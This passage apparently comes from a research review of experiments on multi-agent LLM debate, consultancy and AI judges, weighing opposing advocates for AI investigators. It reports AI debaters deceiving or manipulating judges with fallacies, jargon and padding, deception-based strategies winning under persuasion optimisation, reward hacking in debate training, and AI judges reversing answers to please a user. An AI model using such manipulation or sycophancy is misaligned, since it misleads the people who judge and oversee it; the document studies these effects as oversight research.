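Agents can also search separately. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two agents checked factual claims over three rounds. One searched a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searched the live web. After each round, each agent read the other's answer and could rewrite its query before searching again. If they still disagreed at the end, a third agent decided. The researchers tested several pairings with GPT-4o-mini on 200 claims from each of four datasets.

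| Evidence available to the pair | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.8% |
| Both search Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| Both search the web | 62.9% |
| One searches Wikipedia, the other the web | 71.0% |

Giving the debating agents any one source of evidence raised accuracy by about 11 points, and adding a second kind of source raised it by about 8 more. Argument seems to have contributed less. When the agents could not rewrite their queries in response to each other, accuracy was between 0 and 2.5 points lower, depending on the collection. An earlier method, in which agents debated over a pool of documents retrieved beforehand, scored 68.0 per cent.

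The experiment lacks the control that would settle the question, a single agent with both sources. Without it, the 8-point gain might come from pooling two sources, which doesn't require an opponent. Jeong and colleagues did test a single agent with the Wikipedia collection, but it is a poor substitute for that control because it scored 44.0 per cent, worse than GPT-4o-mini with no tools. The two agents also weren't opponents in the full sense, because their prompts told them to reach a consensus and neither gained by winning.

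Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a similar result by changing one feature of a debate at a time on the same questions. On questions that require facts from several documents, access to retrieval cut the share of wrong final answers from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Neither assigning explicit roles nor raising the number of agents from three to seven had a detectable effect on failures. Although the comparison favours retrieval, since the open-weight models in the study were unlikely to recall every fact the questions needed, the gap is very large.

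A group of agents with better evidence won't necessarily use it. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91 per cent of 500 debates that ended correctly. Failed debates differed mostly in what happened after an error. Agents persisted with a wrong framing of the question in 60 per cent of failed debates, compared with 8 per cent of successful ones.

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) proposes restricting what some agents can see. In his system for writing documents, one agent drafts, a Corroborator checks the draft against all the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without access to them. Software enforces the restriction, so the Critic can't break it as a human reviewer might. Waites reasons that somebody who knows the sources finds it hard to judge whether a draft makes sense on its own. Over 474 tasks, the Corroborator classified 52 per cent of the drafts it reviewed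 as fabricated. Waites did not compare this system with one in which every agent saw everything, so the figure shows that the drafting agent needed checking but not whether the restriction helped.

The opposite restriction is more useful for an investigator, in which the critic sees the sources before it sees the investigator's theory. The experiments with hints and expert notes also support this, since a stated conclusion was enough to change what some agents searched for and what others decided.

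### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares an investigator that has an internal challenger with opposing agents that search separately and have a stake in the result. Tool-MAD gives its agents separate sources but not opposed interests. In the diagnostic systems, the challengers' questions go to the same patient or user as the other agents' questions. The judges in Brown and colleagues' study faced an outside opinion with no evidence behind it.

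Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds would suit the experiment because software can already identify which documents support which answer. In the first arrangement, a single investigator could have 24 actions and an instruction to look for counter-evidence. In the second, two agents trained with rewards for winning would have 12 actions each and argue for different candidates before a separate decider. The third would be the same as the second, except that one agent would also have a document that no search returns, much as the taxi driver at Outreau could point to his golf competition. Comparing the first two arrangements would measure the value of opposed searches and stakes, and comparing the second and third would measure the value of private evidence.

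The existing results suggest that an opponent could help an investigator like Luna, which rarely searched for the candidate that the user had not named. An agent assigned to that candidate would search for it from the start, and might search harder if the evidence looked bad for its side, as Lind and colleagues' student attorneys did. But the instruction to seek counter-evidence already recovered 30 of the 43.5 points that Luna lost, and almost all of Sol's loss, so an opponent would have only the rest to recover. MiniMax often read the counter-evidence and chose the wrong candidate anyway. If MiniMax also made the decision, an opponent that found the same documents would be unlikely to help much.

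## Experiments with opposing AI advocates and a separate judge

An investigator that rules on objections to its own findings can always decide in its own favour, and a separate judge removes that problem. AI researchers have mostly studied the use of a separate judge through debate, a method that Michael and colleagues favour for training AI systems. Unlike the agents in multi-agent debate, the two debaters don't revise their answers or vote. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model, because researchers hope debate will help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

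To measure what the opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question the adviser. In the warehouse case, a debate would have one advocate arguing for arson and another for an electrical fault. A consultancy would have a single adviser arguing for a cause chosen by coin toss. One of the two answers is always right, so a judge who guessed would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

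### Texts that the judge could not read

In 2023, Michael and colleagues found a clear benefit from debates between people. The questions were about science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debating team, could read the whole story, while the judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

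Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than debaters did. But in 52 per cent of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the consultant was defending that answer and the judge never got them to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to quote. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, with judges right 78 per cent of the time after debates and 80 per cent after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as humans did and defended wrong answers poorly, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose them.

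*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes two 2024 studies with AI debaters. Khan and colleagues found gains from debate when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything. The advantage in Khan and colleagues' type of task also shrank when the judge could read the text. Part of the gain therefore came from bringing evidence to the judge. An AI investigator can usually read the whole file itself, so an advocate who quotes a document already in the file should add much less than one who brings a new document.

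### People as judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used judges who already had opinions about the subject, unlike the judges of the science fiction debates. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued both sides of each debate and also played the adviser in consultancies, with reference sources to cite. Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions.

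Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent in 448 debates but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent in 448 consultancies. Debate's final advantage over consultancy was about 15 points among people with mainstream views and 5 among sceptics, though chance could explain the difference among sceptics.

Consultancy is a harsh comparison, however, because the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer to defend in about half the sessions, whereas a neutral investigator tries to be right. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results make it possible to separate good advice from bad.

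| | Judge right after the consultancy, if right at the start | Judge right after the consultancy, if wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 49.3% | 18.9% |

Overall, judges reached the right answer in 84 per cent of sessions with a correct adviser and 37 per cent of those with a wrong one. Debate, with 70 per cent right answers, is therefore better than a single adviser only if the adviser is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. With an adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time, these judges would have been right about 75 per cent of the time, which is better than after debate but worse than if they had accepted every finding. These comparisons assume that people would respond to a sincere investigator as they did to an assigned advocate.

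The human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time when they defended the wrong answer. The same calculation gives a break-even point of roughly 86 per cent for them. An opponent was more useful there, probably because the judges could not read the story and the consultants were better at hiding evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a larger group of 507 people and a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, which argued both sides. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft never existed. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three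 turns of up to 100 words per side, and chose again.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate and fell from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent after consultancy. Only the first change was statistically significant. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are too small to show that the final nine-point gap is more than chance. Even after debate, the judges were only modestly more accurate than random guessing.

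Combining several judges helped. When the researchers pooled the separate votes of people who had read a debate, weighting each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss a debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

### AI models as judges

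Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. These are the results for models they had not instructed to hold any particular belief, with the human judges' results for comparison.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
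| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy and the drop for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. The paper's title accurately describes the changes, but every commercial model was far more accurate than the people before and after debate. The models' training data probably included the facts, so debate gave them little new information.

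The researchers then told AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Among judges given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to its belief may just have been following the first instruction.

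Panels made up of copies of one model performed poorly as judges. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer during discussion 25.8 per cent of the time and a wrong one 17.7 per cent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels with mixed models and personas from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The accuracy of panels with seven copies of one model fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, though chance could explain the fall.

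*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains more of the variation between judges. In its experiments, a strong model answered a programming problem or a puzzle about patterns in grids, and a second copy of the model said whether the answer was right. This critic could agree, so it was not an assigned opponent. A weaker model then judged the answer. In three of five pairings, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when they heard only the first model defend itself. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The three pairings included Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. In those pairings, judges with the critic accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as they did without it.

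The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge checked its claims. In one of the failed pairings, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in 16 to 31 per cent, and otherwise mostly summarised what the two sides had said. An opponent can therefore make a decision-maker less careful, which is a good reason to record whether an AI judge has opened the evidence behind each objection.

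Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals changed almost nothing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found a different result when using debate to train models. With a deliberately weakened judge, letting the first speaker answer the critic raised accuracy almost to the level a stronger judge reached without that extra turn. But the judge's verdicts became less reliable as training went on. A weak judge may need the extra turn more, but may also face debaters that are learning how to persuade it.

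### Rhetoric without evidence

Debate depends on the judge preferring sound arguments to merely persuasive ones. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, using the same facts from the story. The researchers made 68 debates from four stories. Four were ordinary, and in the other 64 one side used a manipulative technique, such as making a claim early to influence how the judge saw the rest, committing logical fallacies, using impressive jargon or padding its speeches. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit.

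The manipulative techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. This happened whether that side accused the culprit or the innocent suspect. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Only 30 per cent of participants could identify the manipulative side. Those who did sided with it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else.

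A live opponent might have reduced the effect. The researchers rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so nobody in the debate objected to a fallacy or pointed out the padding. They also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But the debaters knew nothing about the people they were trying to persuade, and an AI advocate with that information could tailor its rhetoric to them.

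Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The stories may explain this difference better than speaking order does, because the honest side spoke first in the same two stories throughout, and those may have been easier. Carro and colleagues had seen an advantage for the second speaker in 2025, so in their 2026 debates both sides wrote each round without seeing the other's new speech.

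People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who focused on matters such as motive. The first group may have been better at judging to begin with. Still, a designer could easily test whether judges improve when they must list the physical evidence for each side before deciding.

### Unequal advocates

Liu and colleagues deliberately gave one side a rhetorical advantage, but in a real dispute one party may simply have a better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much this affects AI judges in law. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case, and 20 judge set-ups each decided 1,200 pairings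 of arguments by different models. Each advocate's side was chosen at random, so if an advocate won much more than half its pairings, it was because of its arguments rather than the merits of its side.

Across all pairings, the stronger advocate won 58 to about 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63 to 90 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was among the steadier judges, siding with the strongest advocate 66 to 73 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek's chat model did so about 90 per cent of the time. A small warehouse owner with a cheap AI advocate could therefore lose a close case to an insurer with a better one, even if the judge is an AI.

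Swapping the order of the arguments changed the winner in 11 per cent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58 per cent with the smallest GPT set-up, which did no better than a coin toss. That small model had seemed one of the hardest to persuade. Suttle and Lillis suggest that it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones, so a judge that is hard to persuade does not always have good judgement.

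In another test, judges heard only one side. Each judge first decided a case from the facts, then read an argument for the opposite result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw that argument in a fresh prompt, it changed its answer in 11 to 18 per cent of trials. When the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer, it changed its answer in 55 to 66 per cent. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often in the second arrangement. For an investigator that behaves like Claude Sonnet 4.5, hearing one objector after announcing a finding may be worse than hearing two opposed parties before deciding, because with two parties there is no single user to please.

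These cases have no agreed right answer, so Suttle and Lillis can't show how often the better advocate led a judge to the wrong one. A judge should respond to a better legal argument, and some evidence suggests that substance affected the decisions. Advocates that had the arguments from the real case beat copies of themselves that didn't in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. But when two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side, they agreed on the stronger one in only 100 of 180 pairs. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges were evidently responding to some qualities that lawyers don't value.

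### The parts of an opposing party that these debates leave out

In most of the AI debates discussed here, one model argued both sides. Two copies of a model instructed to argue against each other reproduce the form of a contest between parties but little of its substance. The experiments provide evidence about all four features of an opposing party, though only a little for some of them.

AI debaters mostly lack a stake in the result. Human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment competed for places on a leaderboard, but an AI debater with a fixed number of turns loses nothing by arguing badly. Training can partly substitute for a stake. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) had one model argue both sides of questions about stories that the judge could not read. They repeatedly discarded the debating instructions that lost and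 wrote variations on those that won. In one run, the instructions that won most often also led to the most accurate judgments, which suggests that rewarding victory need not make the judge less accurate. In another, strategies based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two of 20 rounds. This training rewards both sides for winning, including the side defending a falsehood. The material in all these debates was fixed in advance, so they don't show whether a stake would make an AI advocate search longer for evidence, as it did for Lind and colleagues' students with weak cases.

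The two debaters always had access to the same evidence, whether that was a story, a set of sources or their shared training. Only the judge sometimes lacked it. The experiments therefore cannot measure the value of a party with evidence of his own, like the taxi driver at Outreau, who knew where he had been on Mother's Day. The nearest evidence is that debaters helped judges who could not read the text. This suggests that a designer with a limited budget for outside challenge should spend it first on people who may hold documents that the investigator's searches don't reach.

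The debate format gives each side a turn to reply, which is only part of a right to be answered. No judge had to give reasons addressing every objection, and gpt-oss-20B's record shows that a judge can receive a criticism without checking it. Judges can also end a debate too soon. In a third of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge ended the session after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the judge's latest reasoning. A useful rule for an AI system would be to allow one more reply whenever the provisional finding changes.

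These experiments almost never use advocates with different sources of error. Suttle and Lillis had different models debate each other, but they did so to make the advocates unequal, not independent. In all five pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, even the judge came from the same developer as the debaters. Among the commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 4 lost the most accuracy after debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Carro and colleagues suggest that its ability may have been too close to the debaters'. Shared mistakes are another possible reason.

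In most of these debates, researchers also knew the right answer and assigned one debater to defend it, which prevented the worst effect of shared errors. In a real investigation, somebody has to think of the right answer before anyone can argue for it. If the warehouse fire started with a cigarette but the model that drafts the two positions considers only arson and the wiring, both advocates will argue for a false finding, and the judge will have to choose one of them.
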